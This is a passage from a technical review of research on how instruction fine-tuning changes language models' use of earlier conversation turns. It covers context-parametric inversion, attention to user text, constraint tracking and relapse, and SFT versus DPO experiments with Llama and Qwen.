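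The model wrote the training replies itself, so it could already respect a preference when reminded. Fine-tuning taught it to do so without a reminder. The experiment didn't include preferences that the user later withdrew, so it didn't test whether the training also increased relapse, which Varshney and Yadav found SFT can do.

### Which data harm and which help

The best-supported harm comes from fine-tuning on short factual answers, which lowered IFEval scores in all six combinations of model and subject that Shi and colleagues tried. They largely prevented this by having the original model answer 9,600 general instructions before training, then keeping the new version close to the original on those answers during training. This reduced the average drop across five tests from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the model learned the new facts about as well. In a related comparison, using answers from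 an existing dataset instead of the model's own increased the drop from 3.1 points to 7.5. All five tests were single-turn, so it is unknown whether this method also protects conversational state.

Adding conversations to the training data usually makes a model better at long conversations. *LIMA*, TurnWise and PrefEval all found this using different methods, although TurnWise suggests that ordinary chat data accounts for much of the effect. There is weaker evidence for choosing especially coherent conversations, because doing so improved single-turn replies just as much.

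There is no good evidence that single-turn training is harmful in itself. Single-turn DPO on varied requests made Olmo better in conversations, while reinforcement learning on maths made models repeat wrong answers more often. The content of the examples seems to matter more than the number of turns.

Few experiments isolate harm to conversational state. None of these studies tests the same model on both conversations with changing constraints and single-turn versions of the same tasks, before and after narrow fine-tuning. Varshney and Yadav come closest on changing constraints, but they trained their models to follow such changes rather than narrowly training them on something else.

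## Why might fine-tuning weaken the use of earlier turns?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Fine-tuning data may contain too many examples that a model can answer without reading the supplied text. A model may come to rely more on the knowledge stored in its weights than on the supplied text. It may also rely too much on its own earlier replies, or misinterpret what the user wants.

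Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning support the explanations about training data and stored knowledge. The evidence about earlier replies and misread intentions comes from models that were already fine-tuned. These two problems may well cause failures in long conversations, but we don't know whether fine-tuning causes or worsens them.

Even the studies that compare models before and after fine-tuning mostly use a single message that contains a passage and a question. Earlier turns are also text given to the model, so the results may carry over to conversations, but these studies didn't test that.

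### Finding one sentence in a long text

*On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It uses a "needle in a haystack" test, which hides one sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. In the paper's example, the answer is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The score is the share of expected keywords in the reply, averaged over 400 combinations of text length and sentence position. The test suits pretrained models because it requires little skill at following instructions.

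With the chat template applied, six of the eight models scored lower after fine-tuning. The largest fall was from 100% to 84.7%. One model improved from 86.9% to 95.6%, and Llama-2-7B hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues then removed the template from the fine-tuned models' input, so that nothing marked the text as the user's. All eight models scored higher, and the one that had fallen to 84.7% recovered to 99.3%. When neither the original nor the fine-tuned models had a template, fine-tuning lowered scores by at most 2.8 points. The fine-tuned models could therefore still find the sentence, but did so less reliably when the prompt looked like a chat.

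One possible reason, proposed in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, is that a model infers its task from the prompt, and fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. Translating prompts into other languages, which makes them less like the mostly English fine-tuning data, restored some abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. Removing the chat template may work the same way.

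### Attention to the user's text

Wang and colleagues suggest more specifically that fine-tuning teaches models to give less weight to text marked as the user's. They measured attention just before each model wrote the first token of its answer. Each layer has several attention heads, which draw on earlier text in parallel. In one middle layer, they chose the head that attended most to the user's text when there was no template.

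In every model examined, adding the template lowered this head's attention to the user's text and raised its attention to the text marked as the model's own. But Llama-3 and Gemma-2 still found the hidden sentence every time at the text lengths used for this measurement, so the shift doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

To test whether the shift matters, Wang and colleagues changed the attention weights directly:

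$$\widehat{\text{Att}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\times\begin{cases}\text{Att}(x,y) & \text{if } y \text{ is in the user's text}\\ \alpha\,\text{Att}(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\text{Att}(x,y)$ is the attention that token $x$ pays to token $y$, $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $Z$ rescales the weights so that they again sum to 1. If 40% of a token's attention went to the user's text, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 would raise that share to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 57%.

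This steering had little effect. Llama-2-13B's retrieval score rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, still below the 95.8% it reached without the template. Its score on QuAC, which tests question answering about a passage, rose from 18.6 to 19.0. On DROP, where the model must also count, add or sort the facts it finds, its score fell from 46.2 to 45.8. The researchers had picked the best $\alpha$ for each model on the retrieval test itself, which favours steering on that test. Attention to the user's text is therefore at most part of the explanation, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

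If the same bias occurs in longer conversations, it should affect some commitments more than others. In the residents' conversation, a model with this bias might stop following the word limit, which is in a user message, but still keep the promise about email, which is in an assistant message. None of these tests included either kind of commitment.

### Training examples that don't need the context

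The bias could come from the training data. If a model learned the capital of France during pretraining, it can answer a question about it without using the passage supplied with the question, so training on that example does little to teach the model to use the passage. Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to training replies that depend very little on the user's input.

They identify such examples with a score for each reply $Y_m$ in a training conversation:

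$$s(Y_m) = \frac{1}{|Y_m|}\sum_{y \in Y_m}\max_{h}\sum_{x \in X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_m}\text{Att}_h(y,x)$$

$X_1$ to $X_m$ are the user's messages so far, and $\text{Att}_h$ is the attention of head $h$ in a small model already fine-tuned on chat data. For each token of the reply, the score takes the highest attention that any head gives to the user's messages, then averages these values over the reply. With a threshold of 0.6, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT counted as depending on the context, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM, two other popular fine-tuning datasets.

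As a remedy, Wang and colleagues added a special marker token to the user's message in each context-dependent fine-tuning example. Users of the fine-tuned models can then add the marker to a request whose answer should come from the supplied text.

The researchers tried this with three pretrained models and the three datasets. Scores on SQuAD, another test of questions about a passage, rose in all nine combinations, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Retrieval sometimes improved much more. Llama-2-7B's retrieval score was 33.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on ShareGPT and 70.1% with the marker, but its MT-Bench rating, which measures general chat quality out of 10, fell from 6.5 to 5.7. Across the nine combinations, MT-Bench ratings rose in six and fell in three.

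These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. The marked examples may share a style or subject as well as a dependence on context, and the model could learn those features from the marker too. Wang and colleagues note this risk and say it is greater when there are few marked examples.

Training only on context-dependent examples can also weaken instruction-following. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained on ShareGPT, on such datasets. The model's answers became more faithful to the supplied text, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers explain part of the fall. In a follow-up check, the score fell by 36.8% on a random sample of instructions and by 22.0% on instructions where the answers had stayed about the same length.

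### Context reliance rises, then falls

Context reliance is how much a reply depends on the supplied text rather than on knowledge stored in the model's weights. Researchers usually measure it by giving a model a text that contradicts something it learned in pretraining, then checking which of the two its answer follows.

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked how much models relied on context throughout fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three general instruction datasets and ran three tests. One used biographies of 500 real people with some details swapped, and another used passages about invented world events. In the third, the model had to complete a famous saying with an unusual word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

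When Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the TULU dataset, the model's accuracy on the invented events rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. On the sayings, it rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Average scores on standard tests of maths, knowledge, reasoning and reading kept rising long after the model's reliance on context had started to drop. They call this pattern context-parametric inversion and found it with all three models and all three datasets.

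Whether fine-tuning appears to weaken context reliance also depends on the baseline. In one of the paper's examples, reliance rose from 30% in the pretrained model to 60% partway through training, then fell to about 35%, which is much lower than the peak but no lower than the starting point.

Further experiments with Llama-2-7B and the Alpaca dataset helped narrow down the cause. To check whether the model had memorised facts during fine-tuning that contradicted the test passages, the researchers removed all training examples that mentioned countries or their capitals, then tested the model on passages with false capitals. Context reliance still rose and fell. The same happened when they kept only the 30% or so of training examples that came with a supplied text.

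The decline almost disappeared when the researchers removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the supplied text. The same filter prevented the decline on SQuAD, where the passage always contains the answer word for word. This is the most direct evidence that redundant context in the training data makes models rely less on context, because the researchers changed the data and observed the effect. However, standard test scores were lower with the filtered Alpaca data.

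### Why the direction might change during training

Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a very small model that has one layer and one attention head. Its input consists of a context $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The model scores every possible answer by adding up what each part of the input suggests:

$$z = \sigma_c\,v(c) + \sigma_s\,v(s) + \sigma_r\,v(r)$$

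$v(c)$ is the list of scores the context contributes, one per possible answer, and $\sigma_c$ is the attention on the context. The other terms are defined the same way. In the main version of the argument, training changes only the attention weights, so the information about Thailand stored in the model stays fixed.

The training data contain two kinds of example. In context-critical examples, only the context indicates the right answer. In redundant examples, the model can already give the answer from pretraining, and the subject indicates it even more strongly than the context does. At least half of the examples are context-critical.

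1. At the start, the model does badly on the context-critical examples. They have a high loss, so they have the most influence on the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. Attention moves towards the context.
2. The model soon gets these examples mostly right, and their influence shrinks.
3. The redundant examples now have more influence. The model can reduce their loss further by attending to the subject, so attention moves back.
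4. At test time, the context says one thing and the model's knowledge says another. The model is most likely to follow the context after the first step and less likely after the second.

If the model gives the right answer to an example a probability $p$, training on that example raises the answer's score with a strength of $1-p$. Suppose $p$ is 0.2 on a context-critical example and 0.7 on a redundant one. The strengths are 0.8 and 0.3, so the context-critical example has more influence. If the probabilities later reach 0.95 and 0.8, the strengths become 0.05 and 0.2, and the redundant example has more influence.

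For the last step, Goyal and colleagues compare the probability of the context's answer $c$ with that of the remembered answer $a$ after $t$ training steps:

$$M_C^{(t)} = \frac{P_t(c)}{P_t(c)+P_t(a)}$$

They prove that $M_C^{(1)}$ is larger than both $M_C^{(0)}$ and $M_C^{(2)}$, and that adding plain factual questions with no context strengthens the pull towards the subject. If training can also change the stored knowledge, the model starts to memorise the answers to the context-critical examples, which makes those examples redundant too.

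The proof covers two training steps in a simplified model and depends on a suitable learning rate. In Llama-2-7B, average attention to the context also rose and then fell, but Goyal and colleagues don't claim that this caused the change in the model's answers. In a large model, information from the context spreads to other positions, so attention to the original words only roughly indicates their influence.

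### Is the model right to be sceptical?

A model that rejects a false statement may be using its knowledge sensibly. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on pretrained and fine-tuned versions of three small models. The short version of each false fact was one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The longer version was a coherent passage that also described Messi's basketball career. The table shows how often each model followed the false text.

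| Model | Short, pretrained | Short, fine-tuned | Passage, pretrained | Passage, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Fine-tuned models were much more likely to reject a false sentence on its own, but they usually accepted the same falsehood in a coherent passage. Pandere and colleagues regard the rejection of unsupported falsehoods as good calibration, meaning that a model accepts claims more readily when the evidence for them is stronger. This calibration is limited, since the claim is just as false in the longer passage.

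*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl et al., 2026) found a similar effect of fine-tuning in a larger comparison. It tested 18 pretrained and fine-tuned models on 3,462 false facts, each expressed in 19 ways. Fine-tuned models tended to follow the false statements less than pretrained models did, and larger models less than smaller ones. Weak claims ("might be") and reports of someone else's belief persuaded models less than average, which seems reasonable. But wording also affected the models when it provided no evidence. Commands to remember the false fact were especially persuasive, as were statements in the tone of an adult talking to a small child.

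Calibration doesn't explain all of Goyal and colleagues' results. Their models also came to rely less on coherent passages. However, these passages put the answers in varied positions and may have been harder to use than Pandere and colleagues' passages, which repeated the false fact. The famous sayings are a clearer exception. A user who asks for a phrase ending in "heavy" isn't making a false claim, so a model that writes "fonder" has failed to follow an instruction.

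Most conversational state consists of choices that are up to the user, such as whether a summary should have bullets, and the model has no stored knowledge that could contradict them. A model's scepticism about false claims is therefore weak evidence that it will ignore a word limit.

Pandere and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that determine whether a model follows the text or its stored knowledge. The heads that mattered were mostly the same before and after fine-tuning, but their influence had changed. When the researchers suppressed five heads that favoured the text, the rate at which the pretrained Gemma model followed the text fell by 83 percentage points. Suppressing random heads in the later layers had almost no effect. As in the retrieval test, fine-tuning seems to have changed how the models use an existing ability without removing it.

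### Differences between training stages

Fine-tuning covers several stages, which can have different effects. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) studied which features of a supplied text predict that a model will use it. They followed four Llama and OLMo models through SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

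Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen text the model used scores higher on some feature than a randomly chosen text it didn't use. A value of 0.5 means the feature doesn't predict which texts the model uses. During SFT, models became more likely to use texts that were fluent, short and similar in wording to the question. (The paper's abstract reports a preference for long texts, but its results show the opposite.) Overall accuracy didn't improve as these preferences developed.

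This could matter in a conversation, where an old constraint may share few words with the latest request. In the residents' conversation, "under 80 words" shares no words with a request for the final version of the summary. But the study didn't test earlier turns, and a feature can predict whether a model uses a text without causing the model to use it.

DPO returned the preferences of Llama-3.2-1B roughly to where they had been before SFT, but in Llama-3.1-8B it strengthened the preference for texts that resembled the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute the different effects to differences between the preferred and rejected examples in the two DPO datasets. This explanation is tentative because the models also differed in size and the pattern was less consistent when the task was to verify a claim. The reinforcement learning stage mostly preserved the direction of DPO's effects.

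### Reliance on the model's own earlier replies

A model can also give too much weight to the conversation. The models that Laban and colleagues tested, for example, relied on answers they had given too soon. Removing a model's earlier replies and checking whether its next reply improves would test for this.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, on real conversations. They kept the user's messages but replaced each earlier model reply with a placeholder or a one-sentence summary. GPT-5 then compared the new replies with those based on the full history.

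Models often replied at least as well with summaries as with the full history, but their replies were slightly worse with placeholders. One reason is that many requests don't depend on earlier replies, and 36.4% of the user's later messages made sense entirely on their own. On sharded maths problems like those of Laban and colleagues, removing the earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

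Huang and colleagues also looked for errors that spread from one reply to the next. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method, UMAP, and later for code that used another, t-SNE. The model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, which introduced a bug. The researchers call this context pollution, and a judge model found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%).

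To test whether the length of the history alone causes such errors, the researchers took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The judge no longer found any of the errors. Length alone didn't reproduce them, but the method partly guaranteed this result, because a model can't carry over a mistake from a reply that has been removed. Some errors might also have disappeared if the model had answered again with the original history.

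*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what remains of a wrong interpretation after the user corrects it. In one example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes this means a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failure. The assistant adds the technical causes but keeps the polished tone of a board presentation.

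They tested Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks, with the same information in different orders:

| Order | Success, Pro | Success, Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Traces of the old interpretation were most common in code, where an early assumption can affect the structure of the whole program. In a small follow-up experiment, an instruction to discard earlier assumptions and start again raised the success rate from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the judge found no remaining traces. Lin and colleagues caution that other effects of order could explain some of their results. They also used Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge, so a model was grading its own replies.

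Neither study compared a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version. Pretrained models also tend to continue in the style of the text they receive, so fine-tuning could have increased this reliance on earlier replies, reduced it or left it unchanged.

### Do users and models misunderstand each other?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the main problem is working out what the user wants. They split the probability of a reply $R$, given the conversation $C_t$, into two parts:

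$$P(R \mid C_t) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C_t)$$

$I$ is a possible intention, $P(I \mid C_t)$ measures how well the model infers the intention, and $P(R \mid I)$ measures how well it carries out a task once the intention is clear. According to Liu and colleagues, multi-turn conversations mainly make the model worse at inferring the intention. Users write short, incomplete messages in their own style, and the model fills the gaps with what an average user would mean. When a dissatisfied user adds a detail, the model may treat it as approval of its last answer.

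In this view, early guesses are a rational result of training for helpfulness, which rewards a plausible answer and often penalises an evasive one. Fine-tuning would then be partly responsible for the guesses. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare models trained with different rewards, or the same model before and after such training, to test this.

Their remedy is a second language model, called the Mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction before the main model answers. The Mediator follows guidelines that another model derives by comparing failed conversations with successful single-turn versions of the same tasks. This improved multi-turn performance without further training the main model.

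Liu and colleagues say that users leave out information, so neither larger models nor better training alone can solve the problem. This part of the argument fits the evidence poorly. In the sharded conversations they use, the user has supplied everything by the final turn, and the same shards were clear enough to models in Laban and colleagues' concatenated condition, which put them in one message.

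With the Mediator, the main model receives only the rewritten instruction, not its own earlier replies. The improvement could therefore come from clearer instructions, from the removal of old mistakes, or from both. An experiment that gave the main model both the rewritten instruction and its earlier replies would help separate these effects.

### Too little history or too much

Giving earlier text more weight can help a model follow a word limit from turn 1, but it can also make the model more likely to keep using an abandoned draft. Giving earlier text less weight can have the opposite effect.

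In the residents' conversation, the user's messages contain the word limit, the request for bullets and the withdrawal of that request. Steering attention towards those messages would strengthen all three, so the model could relapse into using bullets. Deleting the assistant's messages would remove any mistakes in the first summary, but also the only record of the promise not to send it. Huang and colleagues also found messages that made no sense without the reply they referred to, such as a complaint that "the second one is not working".

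Experiments have found similar trade-offs. To teach Llama-2-7B to follow supplied text, Goyal and colleagues added training examples in which the text contradicted known facts. This improved the model's results on the altered biographies but not on the famous sayings, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. *Task Matters* found that prompts that made models rely more on the supplied text improved performance on tasks that needed only that text, but worsened it on tasks that also needed stored knowledge.

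Condensing the history can have mixed effects too. When Lin and colleagues replaced the raw conversation with a summary, success rose from 43.2% to 48.7%, but their score for traces of the old interpretation also rose, from 0.177 to 0.228. Most of the summaries they examined stated an open question as a settled fact. Requiring the model to write down a single current interpretation raised that trace score further, to 0.295.

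Underuse and overuse can also occur together. Fine-tuning might contribute to both through the attention shift that Wang and colleagues measured, away from the user's text and towards the model's own. This shift could make a model neglect what the user asked for while repeating what it wrote itself. To test this, researchers would need to give a model the same conversations before and after fine-tuning, with user instructions that conflict with the model's earlier replies.

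## Can a model learn to track instructions without obeying them?

A model can learn to track instructions without obeying them. Varshney and Yadav trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to list, before each reply, which constraints were active and which the user had withdrawn. On the types of constraint it had trained on, the model got the whole list right in 92% of turns, but its replies followed withdrawn constraints about twice as often as before the training. Further training with DPO then brought that rate below its original level. Every version received the same user messages, so the experiment tests both the damage from fine-tuning and the repair by DPO.

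### The scripted conversations

A program generates the user's side of each conversation from templates, so the correct state is always known. Each conversation has four to eight turns, at most three active constraints at a time, and at least one amendment or withdrawal. Half include a digression and a return to the task.

Training uses 12 types of constraint: all capitals, all lowercase, no commas, a set opening phrase, a set closing phrase, a keyword repeated a given number of times, output only in JSON (a structured data format), an exact number of bullets, a word limit, a banned word, an exact number of paragraphs, and quotation marks around the reply. Six more types appear only in tests: no digits, a set number of sentences, a title in brackets, a postscript, two separate responses, and numbered sections.

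The in-distribution test has 240 new conversations with the training types, and the held-out test has 300 with the unseen types. A model that had only learned 12 separate habits should do well on the first test and badly on the second. A third set of 300 conversations uses new writing tasks and new wordings for the user's instructions.

### Asking the untrained model to keep a list

Before any training, Varshney and Yadav checked whether a prompt would be enough. They told Llama to start each reply with a block listing the active and withdrawn constraints, then answer the user. In turn 8 of the residents' conversation, the block should list the 80-word limit and the closing phrase as active and the bullets as withdrawn. The software removes the block before checking the rest of the reply.

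This made every score worse. Persistence fell by 21 points and conversation success by 19, while relapse rose by 5. The block matched the correct state only 0.3% of the time. Llama left out constraints, confused one type with another, invented constraints from the content of the writing task, and always left the withdrawn list empty.

Asking a model to write down the state can work better when the prompt gives it more structure. Dokme and Heck had five open models write out all the current slots and values in a service conversation, and a program then turned this state into a database query. The prompt listed the possible slots, so the models only had to fill them in. Average task success rose from 27.2% to 32.8%, and to 36.3% when the prompt also included ten worked examples. But the rewritten queries were correct in only about half of the cases where the model's original query had been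 right.

### Three stages of training

In the first stage, the model learns through SFT to summarise a conversation as a state and to write replies that fit a given state. The program supplies the correct states, and the untrained model writes the example replies, making four attempts at each turn.

A filter keeps a turn only if at least one of four attempts satisfies all the active constraints and does not follow a withdrawn one. If all four fail, the conversation ends there. For Llama, 9,238 of 10,723 turns passed.

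The second stage is self-training. The model from the first stage writes both the state and the reply for new conversations. The filter now also requires the state to match the correct one exactly. This produced 9,920 examples from 11,243 turns for further SFT.

The third stage is DPO on pairs of the model's own replies. All three stages use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each round of SFT on Llama took about an hour on two A100 GPUs, and DPO took 17 minutes.

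Relapse was already a problem during filtering. It was the main reason for rejecting turns in the first and second stages, and again when Varshney and Yadav repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B. In the first stage, the filter rejected 1,027 turns for relapse and 485 for breaking an active constraint.

### What SFT did to relapse

After both rounds of SFT, Llama's persistence on the held-out test rose from 0.799 to 0.853, and conversation success rose from 29.0% to 32.7%. But relapse rose from 0.130 to 0.246, a paired difference of 11.6 points with an interval of 7.8 to 15.1.

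Varshney and Yadav also trained versions without the full state, to find out whether writing the list caused the problem:

| Training for Llama | Held-out relapse |
|---|---|
| None | 0.130 |
| Single-turn examples with constraints | 0.164 |
| Conversations, full written state | 0.246 |
| Conversations, written state with active constraints only | 0.276 |
| Conversations, no written state | 0.277 |

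The three versions trained on conversations relapsed at 1.9 to 2.1 times the original rate, while single-turn training raised relapse by only about a quarter. The paper's statement that every supervised version "roughly doubles relapse" is therefore accurate only for the conversation-trained versions. Single-turn training also used far fewer examples (2,237), so a larger single-turn dataset might have raised relapse more.

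Writing the state was therefore not the cause, and may have helped slightly. The version with the full state relapsed 3.1 points less than the version without a state (interval 0.4 to 5.8 points). This advantage disappeared when the model answered without first writing the state.

Qwen2.5-7B did not show the same increase. After SFT, its held-out relapse went from 0.230 to 0.220, while its in-distribution relapse rose from 0.254 to 0.284. Qwen had relapsed much more than Llama before SFT, so it may have had less room to get worse. The doubling has been shown only for Llama, although it recurred when Varshney and Yadav trained Llama again with a different random seed.

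### Was the model really tracking the constraints?

The in-distribution results are the best evidence that Llama could track withdrawals without acting on them. In those results, relapse rose from 0.11 to 0.258, while the written state was exactly right in 91.6% of turns. The wrong states were probably too few to explain all the relapse, even if they were more common after a withdrawal.

These results are also more convincing than results from a recall question asked in a separate copy of the conversation, because the model wrote the list immediately before its reply. When it replied, its context already included a correct statement that the user had withdrawn a rule.

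The 91.6% applies only to the constraint types used in training. On the held-out test, some of the relapse could come from the model failing to track the constraints, so tracking and obeying are less clearly separated for unfamiliar ones.

Changes in the model's general style could also explain some of the increase, because the chance rates come from the untrained model. After SFT, relapse was most common for rules that required no digits, no commas, a fixed number of sentences or a fixed number of paragraphs. A fine-tuned model that wrote shorter, simpler replies would satisfy rules like "no commas" more often by accident.

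### Why filtering gives no signal against relapse

Keeping only the successful replies and training on them is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. An appendix to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, gives its gradient, the direction in which training changes the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c(y)}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

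Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a reply that the model wrote and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The factor $c(y)$ is 1 if the reply passes the filter and 0 if it fails.

If the model writes a summary with the withdrawn bullets, $c(y)$ is 0 and the term for that reply drops out. As in ordinary SFT, nothing in the formula specifically lowers the probability of bullets.

This explains why filtering might fail to reduce relapse, but not why relapse rose. One likely reason is that SFT taught the model to follow any rule stated in the conversation. The single-turn result fits this explanation, because training on those examples made relapse somewhat worse even though they contained no withdrawals.

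The filter may also have removed some of the most useful examples. A conversation ended once all four attempts at a turn had failed, usually because of relapse. The training data would therefore contain fewer of the withdrawals that were hardest for the model, and fewer of the turns after them.

A developer could keep the failed replies and give them a negative weight. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the simplest form of this method is unstable. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss by making a bad reply ever less likely, until the model collapses. The paper's modified loss avoids the collapse and outperformed rejection-sampling fine-tuning on mathematical tests, but the paper does not test it on withdrawn instructions.

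### How 931 pairs of replies reduced relapse

DPO provides the missing signal because its loss includes the rejected reply. Varshney and Yadav built 663 pairs in which the rejected reply followed a withdrawn constraint and the preferred one passed every check. In another 284 pairs, the rejected reply broke an active constraint. They dropped 16 pairs that were too long and trained on the remaining 931 for 59 steps, starting from the model that had completed both rounds of SFT.

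They also ran three ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to see how much it matters. In one, they swapped the preferred and rejected replies in half of the pairs. In each of the other two, they used only one kind of pair.

| Version of Llama | Success, held-out | Persistence, held-out | Relapse, held-out | Relapse, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.0% | 0.799 | 0.130 | 0.11 |
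| SFT | 32.7% | 0.853 | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| SFT + DPO, half the labels swapped | 32.0% | 0.849 | 0.242 | 0.240 |
| SFT + DPO, active-constraint pairs only | 31.7% | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.308 |
| SFT + DPO, relapse pairs only | 34.3% | 0.827 | 0.142 | 0.102 |
| SFT + DPO, both kinds | 37.0% | 0.834 | 0.094 | 0.042 |

With both kinds of pair, held-out relapse fell from 0.246 to 0.094, 3.6 points below the untrained model (interval 1.1 to 6.5). The model also kept most of its gain in persistence. In-distribution conversation success reached 55.4%, up from 35.0% after SFT and 27.5% before training.

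DPO did not make the model better at writing the state. Its in-distribution lists were exactly right in 89.3% of turns after DPO and 91.6% before, so the improvement came from replies that followed the lists more closely. Varshney and Yadav read this as a sign that the SFT model was already tracking which rules were withdrawn "and had not been told that this mattered".

Swapping half the preference labels removed the benefit, even though the model trained on the same replies for the same number of steps. The reduction in relapse therefore depends on which reply is labeled as preferred for DPO, and extra training on the replies alone does not produce it.

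The active-constraint pairs increased relapse by 3.8 points compared with SFT alone (interval 1.5 to 6.4), even though this version had the highest persistence in the table. This supports the idea that rewarding a model only for following rules also makes it follow withdrawn ones. Preference optimisation is therefore not enough by itself, and the pairs have to include the mistake developers want to prevent.

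Training on relapse pairs alone achieved about two thirds of the full reduction in relapse, but persistence fell slightly. Adding the active-constraint pairs lowered relapse by another 4.7 points. The content of those pairs may not have caused the improvement, because the relapse-only version trained for 41 steps instead of 59.

### Comparison with a perfect ledger

An alternative to training is to have outside software keep track of the rules in force. Varshney and Yadav put a ledger of these rules at the start of every user message to the untrained Llama. The software took the rules directly from the script, so the ledger was always correct. A real product would have to work them out from what the user wrote.

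On the held-out test, the untrained model with the ledger succeeded in 39.0% of conversations and the fully trained model in 37.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The untrained model with the ledger had better persistence (0.877 against 0.834), but the trained model had lower relapse (0.094 against 0.148). In-distribution, the trained model had lower relapse and a success rate 9.2 points higher.

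Even with a perfect ledger, the model relapsed slightly more often than the untrained model, whose rate was 0.130. This may be because the original request was still in the conversation and the ledger did not record that the user had withdrawn it.

When the ledger also listed the withdrawn rules under the heading "do not follow", however, relapse rose sharply, to 0.380. Mentioning a rule may make a model more likely to act on it, even when the text says not to. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word and found that naming the word had raised its probability in just over a quarter of the failures. In most of the other failures, the instruction had lowered the probability too little or barely changed it, so this effect is only one reason prohibitions fail.

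*Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) found that a one-sentence note about a withdrawal reduced relapse in an 8-billion-parameter model writing code, so the wording or placement of the reminder may also matter. The problem also did not extend to lists that the fine-tuned Llama wrote itself, since leaving the withdrawn rules out of them did not reduce relapse.

### Replications and failed criteria

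Varshney and Yadav repeated the main experiment with a second random seed for Llama, with new wordings, and with Qwen2.5-7B. The relapse rates in the table are from the held-out test unless marked otherwise.

| Setting | Untrained | Perfect ledger | SFT | SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first seed | 0.130 | 0.148 | 0.246 | 0.094 |
| Llama, second seed | 0.124 | 0.145 | 0.263 | 0.097 |
| Llama, new wordings | 0.168 | 0.163 | 0.268 | 0.134 |
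| Qwen | 0.230 | 0.244 | 0.220 | 0.144 |

DPO reduced relapse in every row, by 7.6 to 16.6 points compared with SFT. Conversation success was also higher after DPO than in the untrained model in every setting. On Qwen, it rose from 16.3% to 27.7% with SFT and to 35.7% with DPO, compared with 26.0% for the untrained model with the perfect ledger. With the new wordings, though, the trained Llama succeeded in 34.0% of conversations, fewer than the 40.3% for the untrained Llama with the ledger.

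DPO clearly undid the harm from SFT on Llama, but it is less certain that a fully trained Llama relapses less than one with no extra training. The reduction was 2.6 points with the second seed, and its interval ran from a reduction of 5.6 points to an increase of 0.4. With the new wordings, the reduction was 3.4 points, and the interval just touched zero. The evidence for a further improvement is stronger on Qwen, where the reduction was 8.6 points, with an interval of 5.3 to 11.8.

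Varshney and Yadav set criteria for success before each set of experiments. The relapse rate had to be lower than the untrained model's, with an interval for the difference that excluded zero. Qwen met this criterion, but Llama narrowly missed it both with the second seed and with the new wordings.

SFT failed more clearly, meeting none of its earlier criteria. These required it to raise conversation success, lower relapse, and do about as well as the perfect ledger. They also required a model trained to write the state to keep at least half of its gain when it answered without writing the state. The researchers added the DPO stage after the original plan, but they set its criterion before running it.

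### What the training cost

The trained Llama became worse at following other instructions. On IFEval's 541 single-turn prompts, the share of replies that satisfied every instruction fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. This is the strict prompt-level score defined in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced IFEval. Varshney and Yadav had set a limit of two percentage points for this loss.

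Most of the loss came from SFT, which had already lowered the score to 66.7%. The total loss is much smaller than the average 45-point loss that Shi and colleagues found after training on short factual answers.

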